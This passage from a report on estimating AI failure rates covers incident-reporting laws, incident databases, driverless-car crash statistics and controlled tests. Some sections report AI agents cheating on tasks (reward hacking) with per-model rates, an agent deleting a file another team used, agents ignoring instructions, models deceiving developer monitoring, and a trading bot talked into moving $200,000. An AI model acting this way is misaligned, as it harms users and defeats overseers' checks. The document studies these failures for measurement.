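- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

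Developers have 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have covered only much larger harms: at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage.

The European and Californian definitions overlap only partly. A model that deceived its developer's monitors but hurt nobody could be a critical safety incident in California without being a serious incident in the EU. A recruitment system that broke European discrimination law could qualify only in the EU. The refund agent's most likely serious failure, a large financial loss, might count as serious harm to property in the EU, but it fits none of California's four categories unless it is catastrophic. An insurer who looked only at reports under SB 53 could therefore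 find no incidents among agents that move money, even if those agents had lost large sums.

### How disclosure sets the count

Shaffer Shane and colleagues built the Observatory partly because databases that rely on the news miss many failures. Journalists favour events that are novel or emotive, or that caused a measurable harm such as a death. An agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files rarely makes the news, but its user may well post a screenshot. The researchers identified 698 incidents from 183,420 transcripts posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026.

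The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing AI scheming rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But the comparison does not account for growth in the use of agents. Dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a 2.9-fold increase, which a near-tripling in the use of agents could explain without any change in the failure rate. The same doubt applies to the jump from 158 incidents in June 2026 to 306 in July, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) notes that the Observatory relies on what users post on X. The Observatory's count may therefore miss failures that businesses prefer not to publicize, such as a refund agent overpaying customers.

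Developers know more about their own systems' failures than any outside archive, but they decide what to publish. In early September, Hennis (2026) observed in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, a post on a training firm's website, that OpenAI had no standard for reporting misbehaviour, and judged that an OpenAI episode involving a wiki fell below the EU's threshold for a serious incident. Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed six new incidents at once and introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By 16 October it had published 19 cases, most from May or June, as Fortune reported that month in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents…*.

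A plot of those cases by publication date would show far more misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents in the autumn, because the company's disclosure had changed. Public counts omit episodes that a developer is still examining, and a developer that publishes nothing has a count of zero. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis of incidents in which frontier models acted against real systems without authorisation, relies on reports from OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, from Anthropic and from the UK AI Security Institute. An insurer who compared developers by their published incidents would charge the most open ones the highest premiums.

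Developers do not see every incident either. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

### A media-based count against a mandatory one

Researchers can check an incident database against a more complete record in California. Companies that test autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads must report each collision to its Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days, and their mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database, which had 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

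The two records overlap from January 2019 to February 2025. The paper gives the overlap as 85 months, but those dates span only 74, so either the dates or the count is wrong. The database recorded at most four incidents in any month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one, so one series accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series by up to six months in either direction raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

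Some mismatch is natural, because the state's record includes minor bumps that no newspaper would cover. Abraham and colleagues therefore also tested whether the two records would lead a regulator to the same broad conclusion. Borrowing from the way health agencies track epidemics, they defined six phases for a type of harm:

1. no evidenced occurrence
2. rare occurrence
3. rapid expansion
4. endemic and unmitigated
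5. endemic and mitigated
6. rare and mitigated

They then applied the same rules to both records. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as agreement beyond chance, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement:

κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062.

The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put those months in the first phase. They could never match the state's phases, because the state recorded at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, taking the paper's figure of 85 months in total, the phases matched 13 times, or one month in three, against about one in five expected by chance. The database therefore did slightly better than the kappa suggests when it had any incidents, but a regulator relying on it would still have been wrong about the phase most of the time.

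An algorithm for finding abrupt changes gave a similar result. It found three changes in the database's series and five in the state's, but only two appeared in both. The database's series did not show the state's changes in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, which Abraham and colleagues tentatively link to the pandemic's effect on testing and to the suspension of Cruise, a robotaxi company.

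From December 2020 to November 2024, the period with mileage data, the raw number of incidents barely changed, while the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month. Abraham and colleagues take this to suggest that the incidents resulted from growing deployment rather than growing risk. But the p-value for the trend was 0.274, so if the rate had been constant, a trend at least that steep would have appeared about 27% of the time. The decline therefore doesn't establish that the cars became safer, though nothing in the data suggests they became more dangerous.

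### What expert reading recovered

Abraham and colleagues argue that people who know an industry can learn more from the database than an algorithm can. To show this, they read the autonomous-vehicle reports without using company mileage or safety data. They excluded Teslas, because a human driver supervised each one, and looked for signs that companies were putting more or fewer cars on Californian roads. They picked out the first incident involving the robotaxi company Waymo, in February 2016, an incident in June 2022 that marked the expansion of Cruise, another robotaxi company, and one in October 2023, after which Cruise withdrew.

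They report that this reading recovered two of the most important changes in the state's collision record. The algorithm had placed the nearest changes in that record in December 2021 and August 2023, so the reading dated them about six months and two months late, respectively. The test was not blind, because the same paper had already analysed the collisions. An independent panel that had never seen the state's record might have chosen other events as turning points.

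The reading also depends on the assumption that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so changes in the number of incidents mainly reflect changes in mileage. This may well be true of robotaxis, but a method that relies on it can detect changes in exposure and not in risk, as Abraham and colleagues acknowledge. An expert who read reports about refund agents in the same way might learn when shops began using them widely, but not how often they fail.

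### Deepfakes and a substitute for exposure

Nobody knows how many deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) people make, and no authority collects mandatory reports on them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. They estimated exposure by adding up the stars, or likes, that users gave eight major deepfake projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, halving the weight of a star every two years. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention.

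The raw count of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for all 43 remaining months. The jump remained when Abraham and colleagues changed the two-year half-life and the model's other settings. But all these checks still used stars to measure exposure. A star does not show that anyone made a deepfake, and a fraudster who uses a commercial app leaves no star. If use grew faster than stars did, the adjusted series would rise even if each use was no more harmful than before. Abraham and colleagues accept that their result describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, not the risk per use.

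They used some judgment in naming the new phase. Under their six-phase rules, the period after March 2022 counted as "endemic and mitigated". They instead called it "endemic and unmitigated", on the grounds that no outside intervention had been shown to reduce deepfake risk structurally, although they also found a significant fall after TikTok changed its policy in August 2020. A regulator might respond very differently to the two labels.

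Readers can mistake an incident database's descriptions for measurements. Abraham and colleagues cite an early 2026 blog post in which the AI Incident Database described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

### Forecasting the count

Steady growth in an incident database can be a poor guide to its later growth. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, covered 101 new incident numbers for August to October 2025, and Atherton's February 2026 roundup covered 108 for the following three months. The numbering implies 109 more for February to April 2026. The database then added 148 from May to July. A Poisson model, which treats incidents as arriving independently at a constant average rate, would have predicted about 106 for that period and given less than one chance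 in a thousand of 148 or more.

Atherton explains that some of the new entries came from working through older reports, and one concerns a scam dated to January 2020, so the entries do not show that AI suddenly became more dangerous in May. At least 15 of the 148 are about Kosovo, where reports of AI-generated media around an election prompted Atherton to search back through the local press. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25 entries under political influence operations. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred.

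A better model would allow for this unevenness. In a Poisson model the variance of the counts equals their mean, but Abraham and colleagues found a variance 12 to 14 times the mean in the data for their two case studies. If the whole database were that uneven, the standard deviation of a three-month count would be about 36 instead of 10, and a count of 148 would not be unusual. The forecast would then range from about 35 to 175 new incidents, which reflects the uncertainty better but is too wide to be very useful.

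Abraham and colleagues made their own forecast for autonomous vehicles. Their rules classified the industry as in "rapid expansion" in February 2025, and a standard time-series model projected a return to "endemic and mitigated". Both this model and the Poisson model predict what the database will contain. An accurate forecast would help the database's editors plan their work, but an insurer estimating the risk per deployment would still need to know the exposure and how many incidents go unreported.

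### What the counts can still support

A single well-documented incident can show that a kind of harm is possible. Atherton's list of additions for May to July 2026 includes two close precedents for the refund agent. A user on X reportedly used a Morse code prompt to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens. A customer-support bot at Meta reportedly let people take over prominent Instagram accounts. If the reports are accurate, outsiders have talked such agents into misusing their powers, and the company has good reason to test whether a customer could do this to the refund agent. But the incidents can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because nobody has counted the trading bots and support bots that worked properly.

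Incident records can also help compare kinds of failure, under certain conditions. If the same agents could have suffered both kinds, exposure cancels out:

reports of kind 1 / reports of kind 2 = (rate 1 × reporting probability 1) / (rate 2 × reporting probability 2).

The ratio of reports of two kinds of failure matches the ratio of their actual rates only if people are equally likely to report both kinds. The Agent Incident Registry has 110 records of attacks and 92 of failures without an attacker, but this does not show that attacks are more common, because security researchers search for attacks, while a company may not disclose its own agent's mistakes. The 92 records are still a reason to test for failures without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry's records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents, and found that every test case involves an attacker.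 A company that relied on those tests alone would not find out whether the refund agent overpays honest customers.

Finally, a count can set a loose lower bound on a rate. Suppose investigators confirm that six deployments of refund agents had serious incidents, and the company is confident that there have been at most 2,000 such deployments. Then at least 0.3% had a serious incident, and unreported cases can only raise that figure. The investigators would have to check each case, because the AI Incident Database accepts allegations and people can fake screenshots. The bound would rule out a prior of 0.1%, but it is compatible with both the managers' 1% and the critic's 10%.

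## Rates where exposure is recorded

Driverless cars log every mile, so their crash records can have the denominator that incident databases lack. But US rules require operators to report crashes, not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an article from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. Santoro (2026) therefore slightly overstates the case in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* by calling driverless cars the one field of AI where the problem of missing denominators "largely does not exist".

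The miles also have to cover the same driving as the incidents. Abraham and colleagues calculated a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles, but they warn that the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the miles only from California. Even when the two match, someone has to decide which human drivers to compare the cars with and which future cars the rate applies to.

### Waymo against different human drivers

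By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police records of passenger vehicles in the same counties. The human rate excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Waymo calculates that it had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes instead of 58.

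For an independent IIHS comparison described in *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) collected 977 incidents that operators had reported to the federal government from 2021 to 2024. They removed those that were not real crashes, happened off public roads or involved a car under manual control. They read the remaining 736 accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

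Waymo had nine property-damage insurance claims in 25.3 million miles, according to a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that is cited in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026). The study compared Waymo's cars with all insured drivers and with drivers of recent models. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) instead used Uber drivers in San Francisco as the comparison group.

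The table gives rates per million miles. The intervals for Waymo are calculated from the number of crashes or claims, with the same exact Poisson method that the company uses.

| What counts | Human drivers | Waymo's miles | Waymo's rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or death | All, weighted towards Waymo's areas | 271.3 million | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | −95% |
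| Crashes with any injury | All, weighted towards Waymo's areas | 271.3 million | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crashes with an airbag deployment | All, weighted towards Waymo's areas | 271.3 million | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Crashes a person would report to police | All in the same urban areas | 50 million | 1.28 (0.99 to 1.63) | 4.06 | −68% |
| Property-damage claims | All insured drivers | 25.3 million | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.68) | about 3.0 | −88% |
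| Property-damage claims | Drivers of recent models | 25.3 million | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.68) | about 2.5 | −86% |
| All reported crashes in San Francisco | Uber drivers | 1.0 million | 14.1 (7.7 to 23.6) | 15.5 | −9% |

Waymo does better in every row, and only the comparison with Uber drivers could easily be due to chance. That comparison is also biased towards the humans, because Waymo had to report every contact while Uber drivers could leave out minor ones. There is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers, though the size of the advantage depends on the comparison.

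Companies are more likely than drivers to report minor crashes, which can reverse a comparison of their crash rates. IIHS also notes that a slight bump can damage an expensive sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang 2026) counts 648 Waymo crash reports in roughly 116 million miles between June 2025 and April 2026, or 5.59 per million. Without a correction, this would suggest that Waymo crashes 38% more often than people, whose rate IIHS puts at 4.06. IIHS's correction relies on judgment. When Jang had a language model apply a similar test to a similar set of reports, it classed 26.8% as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with IIHS's 21.6%. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 68% to 61%.

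The location of the human drivers used for comparison may matter more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, whereas Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and they are based on comparisons with different human drivers. IIHS averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave extra weight to the districts its cars use most, which tend to be denser and more dangerous. Removing Waymo's correction for unreported injuries would lower its figure only to about 85%.

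The human crash rate that Waymo uses for comparison in San Francisco also changes as its cars spread out. It was 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's figures to March 2026 and 6.71 three months later. If the human data stayed the same, the newly added miles were in places where human drivers have about 4.3 injury crashes per million miles.

Analysts can also go wrong by comparing a rate that counts crashes with one that counts crashed vehicles. Waymo points out that the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Dividing by 3.2 trillion miles gives 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, so it should be compared with the second figure. Compared with the first, a fleet as safe as human drivers would look about 1.8 times as dangerous.

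Some people would rather compare driverless cars with sober, attentive drivers, the most demanding reference class. Waymo uses such a driver as a standard in simulations but cannot calculate a real crash rate for one, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

### A benchmark that changes the verdict

Chen and Shladover's data on Cruise, then Waymo's rival in San Francisco, show how much the result can depend on which human drivers the cars are compared with. Cruise's driverless cars had 44 crashes in about 727,000 miles, or 60.5 per million miles, nearly four times the Uber drivers' rate of 15.5.

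Cruise had compared its cars with a different group, people driving leased ride-hail cars in the same city. Researchers estimated that this group had one crash every 15,414 miles, or 64.9 per million. Against that benchmark, the same Cruise record is about 7% better than human driving. Chen and Shladover think the estimate is too high, partly because it may count some crashes twice. The two data sets behind it gave 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles when analysed separately. The Uber figure may be too low, since drivers do not report everything. An analyst could reasonably defend several of these rates, and how safe Cruise appears depends on which one they choose.

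### Empty cars

Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo's cars drove nearly half of their California miles without a passenger in the third quarter of 2026. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate per vehicle mile.

In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang looked at crashes that involved a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment. Someone was hurt in 14% of those involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one, and 66% of comparable crashes involving human drivers. Leaving out the empty cars removes about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars. Waymo replies that airbag deployments, which do not depend on whether anyone is in its car, have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is a good reason to think empty cars do not explain most of Waymo's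 advantage. A passenger deciding whether to ride still needs the rate for occupied cars, but the rate for pedestrians should include empty cars because they can hit people too.

### How many miles without a death

In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. This is the classical calculation that Zhao and colleagues compared with their own method, and it works in the same way as the bound for the refund agent company's twelve clean releases. At the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when

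n = ln(20) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Even a car safer than human drivers could easily fail a test that requires driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance.

At the end of June 2026, Waymo was less than 4 million miles short of 275 million, a distance that seemed enormous when companies had little driverless mileage. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it would have passed that distance in early July.

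The demonstration also requires that nobody died, which Waymo's published data can't confirm because they don't separate deaths from serious injuries. Its three serious crashes could include fatal ones. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. Waymo considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths. The human figure is also a national average that includes freeways, which Waymo excludes from its own comparison.

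RAND's calculation also assumes a constant death rate. Zhao and colleagues say this assumption fits a finished car in unchanging conditions. Waymo's miles come from several cities and many software releases. Adding them together treats all that driving as one reference class.

### Another company

Waymo's crash rate would have been a poor predictor of Cruise's. In Chen and Shladover's data, Waymo had 14.1 crashes per million driverless miles in San Francisco. At that rate, Cruise would have had about 10 crashes in its 727,000 miles, but it had 44. Both companies ran driverless taxis in the same city at about the same time, under the same federal reporting rules. Cruise's crashes also seem to have been more serious on average. Teoh and colleagues judged that 35% of them might have warranted a police report, compared with 18% to 19% for other operators.

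An analyst can also combine or separate companies' records without noticing. Federal crash reports have a field for the type of driver. Waymo enters "none" for its driverless cars, while Cruise entered a code for a remote operator. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang found that selecting "none" for 2021 to 2024 returned 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Someone could publish those results as the safety record of driverless cars in general, when nearly all the crashes are from one company. Including the remote-operator code adds 120 crashes, but a person might have been steering some of those cars.

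### A new city

Jang's paper on insurance pricing asks how well Waymo's record in some cities predicts its record in another. The crash reports per million miles were:

| City | Crash reports | Estimated miles | Rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 million | 2.90 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 million | 6.98 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 million | 7.23 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 million | 10.15 |

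An insurer who applied the combined rate from the other three cities to Phoenix would have expected 345 crash reports, but the actual number was 134. The same method would have predicted 39 for Austin, which had 74. In Jang's tests, a single pooled rate did far worse than models that allowed the rate to vary by city.

Austin's figure is doubtful, however, because Jang estimated each city's mileage from its share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. That method understates recent driving in a city where the service was growing fast. Waymo's published totals suggest that its cars drove nearly 7 million miles in Austin in the first four months of 2026, almost as many as Jang estimated for the city over all eleven months, so the true rate must have been lower. In Waymo's figures, Austin has the lowest injury rate of the five areas, at 0.52 per million miles, though that rate is based on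 only about 11 crashes.

Jang also used a model to estimate how similar cities are from their road layouts, population, commuting and past crashes, and gave more weight to the records of similar cities. The model placed Boston close to San Francisco, and Denver close to Austin and Phoenix. Tested on only four cities, the method did no better than treating all cities as exchangeable. Simulations suggested that even if the method measured similarity correctly, about twelve cities would be needed to show reliably that it beat a simpler measure of similarity.

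Before any local driving, the model's estimate for Miami was 0.68 crash reports per million miles, with a 95% interval from 0.045 to 11.3. That interval spans a factor of 250, so an insurer could hardly use it to set a premium. The central estimate is also less than a quarter of the lowest rate in any city Jang studied, which suggests a flaw in the model.

A fleet's record in a new city takes time to become informative. According to Waymo, as quoted by CleanTechnica, human drivers would have had about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the miles its cars drove in Atlanta, while its cars had none. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30% chance of having none. Waymo's website nevertheless shows this as a 100% reduction. The company had been more cautious in 2025, when it left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparison because they had too few miles (Waymo, 2025).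 Atlanta had no reported crashes then, so leaving it out did not hide a bad record.

### A new software version

Waymo combines all its software releases in one record. It argues that dividing the miles by release would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that researchers studying automatic emergency braking often combine data from several manufacturers. Pooling the releases is reasonable for measuring the technology's overall effect so far, but it can hide a recent change.

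Waymo's cumulative totals for March and June 2026 imply about 27 injury crashes over the 50.7 million miles driven between the two dates, or 0.53 per million miles, down from 0.71 before. The drop could be due to chance, and later corrections to the data could also have affected it. If a faulty release had instead doubled the injury rate during those three months, the cumulative rate would have risen only from 0.71 to 0.84, and Waymo could still have reported 78% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

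Separate records for each version would solve this problem, but Waymo publishes its miles by city, not by version. Jang's pricing model estimates that the most common version had about 14 times the crash rate of an older one. Without mileage for each version, the difference may only mean that the common version drove much further. The missing mileage may also explain the model's low estimate for Miami. The available record therefore cannot show whether a new release carries a different risk, which is what an insurer would most want to know.

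### Choosing a denominator in medicine

A mile is an obvious unit of exposure for a car, but medical AI has no equivalent. Counting recalls per authorised device, for example, would treat a product in one clinic the same as a product in a thousand hospitals. Santoro writes that hospitals track adverse events but that no major regulator has a method for turning the counts into rates. He describes three possible denominators:

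- **Model outputs:** every prediction, score or warning, whether or not a clinician sees it.
- **Assisted decisions:** every time the AI makes a recommendation and a clinician responds.
- **Patient encounters:** every visit or stay during which an AI system is active in any way.

In this invented example, two hospitals use software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each treats 50,000 patients a year, who stay five days on average. The first hospital's software scores every patient hourly and contributes to 30 cases of harm. The second's scores them daily and contributes to 20.

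| Denominator | Hourly software | Daily software |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 30 in 6,000,000, or 5 per million | 20 in 250,000, or 80 per million |
| Assisted decisions | 30 in 10,000, or 0.3% | 20 in 4,000, or 0.5% |
| Patient encounters | 30 in 50,000, or 0.06% | 20 in 50,000, or 0.04% |

The same 30 harms give a rate of 5 per million, 0.3% or 0.06%, depending on the denominator. The choice of denominator also changes which product looks safer. The hourly software harmed more patients than the other product, but its rate per output is one sixteenth as high. Its maker could reduce that rate to a sixtieth of its current value by scoring patients every minute, without preventing any harm.

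Counts of assisted decisions are harder to inflate but can still mislead. Software that raises more false alarms gives clinicians more recommendations to respond to, which enlarges the denominator. If the software misses a case of sepsis, clinicians may have no recommendation to respond to, so the harm has no matching decision. Santoro adds that most electronic health records do not mark which decisions involved AI, although better logging could fix that.

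If the hospitals' patients are alike, encounters are the best basis for choosing between these two products, because a patient's risk does not depend on how often a computer recalculates a score. Encounters would be less useful for comparing software that guides every treatment with software that rarely does anything. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, because an average can hide harm to one group. Each breakdown creates more reference classes with fewer cases in each. Whichever denominator is used, establishing that the AI caused the harm would require a comparison with patients treated without it.

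### Deployments or payments

The refund agent's base rates are all calculated per deployment, so a small shop counts as much as a huge retailer. Suppose the chatbots averaged 50,000 conversations per deployment and the money-moving agents averaged 2 million payments. The chatbots then had 4 incidents in 20 million conversations, or 0.2 per million, and the money-moving agents had 6 incidents in 120 million payments, or 0.05 per million. The money-moving agents' incident rate is ten times the chatbots' rate per deployment but a quarter of it per action.

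If the refund agent handles 10,000 complaints at a small shop, the chance of a serious incident is 0.2% using the chatbot rate and 0.05% using the rate for money-moving agents. Both are far below the company's 5% limit. At a large client with 2 million complaints, the chances are 33% and 10%, both above the limit. The managers and the critic would then agree on whether to release the agent in each case, even without settling which reference class is right.

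These figures assume that risk grows in proportion to the number of actions, which makes sense if each payment carries a small, independent chance of a serious mistake. But if most incidents come from a flaw that a dishonest customer can find in the first week, a small shop might be in nearly as much danger as a large one. The company could check by comparing large and small deployments in its records, but six incidents among the money-moving agents are probably too few to settle the question.

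## Failure rates measured in controlled tests

A laboratory can count every opportunity for failure because it creates them all. Suppose the refund agent will handle 10,000 complaints at a small shop. The chance of a serious incident per complaint must be below about 5 in a million to keep the overall chance below 5%. About 584,000 test runs without a serious failure would support a per-complaint chance that low with 95% confidence, by the formula applied earlier to the company's twelve clean releases. A company could simulate that many complaints before release.

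The calculation holds only if real complaints resemble the simulated ones. A test's failure rate is the share of runs that fail in the chosen scenarios, so choosing the scenarios also means choosing the reference class.

### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks (reward hacking). Gray Swan records the share of runs in which an agent cheated in each of 25 scenarios, then averages the shares. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant ran five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file another team was still using.

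| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of models with similar rates is uncertain. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

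The cheating rates of two Google models differ about eightfold, which counts against using "the same developer's models" as a reference class. The three Google models in the table average 30%, which is far from the rate of any one of them. The developer seems to matter, since the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, but Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as its successor. A forecaster might narrow the class to Google's newest generation, whose rates range from 8.0% to 19.5%. That would be a sensible class to name in advance, but anyone who proposes it after reading the table already knows that it leaves out the worst result.

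### Who chooses the scenarios

Gray Swan's researchers write the test items themselves and keep them private so they stay out of training data. The secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to pass, but also prevents buyers from checking how closely the scenarios resemble their own work. An average of 8% could mean that a model cheats every time in two scenarios and never in the other 23, or that it cheats about one time in twelve in all of them.

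The rate in real use depends on how often each situation comes up:

rate in use = Σ (share of real uses like scenario s) × (failure rate in scenario s).

The tracker gives every scenario the same weight. Different weights can reverse a ranking, as they do for these two invented versions of the refund agent:

| | Ordinary complaint | Customer who keeps demanding more | Average of the two | Rate if 1 customer in 1,000 keeps demanding more |
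|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.01% | 20% | 10.0% | 0.03% |
| Version B | 0.1% | 5% | 2.6% | 0.10% |

Version B fails about a quarter as often in the test but more than three times as often in use. Faisal notes that Gray Swan publishes its results for each environment, so a buyer who knows its mix of work could weight them to match.

The ranking also depends on the kind of failure. Google's newest models were among the most resistant in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. For an agent that reads messages from strangers and can send them money, this resistance may matter more than a low cheating rate.

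Other tests of cheating give very different figures. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of their passes under ordinary conditions involved cheating. It cites two earlier audits that found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The models, denominators and detection methods all differed, so no single factor explains the gap.

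Most auditors use another AI model to read the transcripts, so measured failure rates depend on what that model detects. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, describes its figures as what its current tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model.

### From a small test to millions of uses

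Some failures are too rare to appear in a test of ordinary size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate how likely they are from tests in which nothing went wrong. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that has produced a hundred safe replies may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest values of p, and a larger deployment will include queries with even higher values.

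The method first estimates p for every test query, either by sampling many replies or by calculating it from the probabilities the model assigns to words. It then converts each p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For many distributions, the mathematics of extreme values predicts that the highest scores will fall close to a straight line,

ln(1/n) = aψ + b,

where ψ is the score that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger values of n.

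Suppose the company estimates p for 1,000 customer messages. One message in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of making the refund agent overpay, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line it falls by another quarter with every tenfold increase in n:

| One message in | Has at least this chance of causing an overpayment |
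|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

If the line held for all messages, a million messages would produce about eight overpayments. A test that tried each of 1,000 messages once would have a 99% chance of finding no overpayments.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries seeking instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000. Some misses were much larger, and the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve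 to all the scores.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across as many as 500,000 queries. With 1,000 test queries, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with more than 300 for the simpler method. Even the smaller error could put the refund agent on either side of the company's 5% limit.

The method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use a model in new ways. If dishonest customers learn which messages work on the refund agent and share them, the worst messages will become more common than the line predicts.

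### Forecasts checked after release

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared rates of misbehaviour forecast before a model's release with those seen afterwards. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed its reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader then checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flagged was the forecast, and the same grader measured the real rate after release. Across several releases, the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

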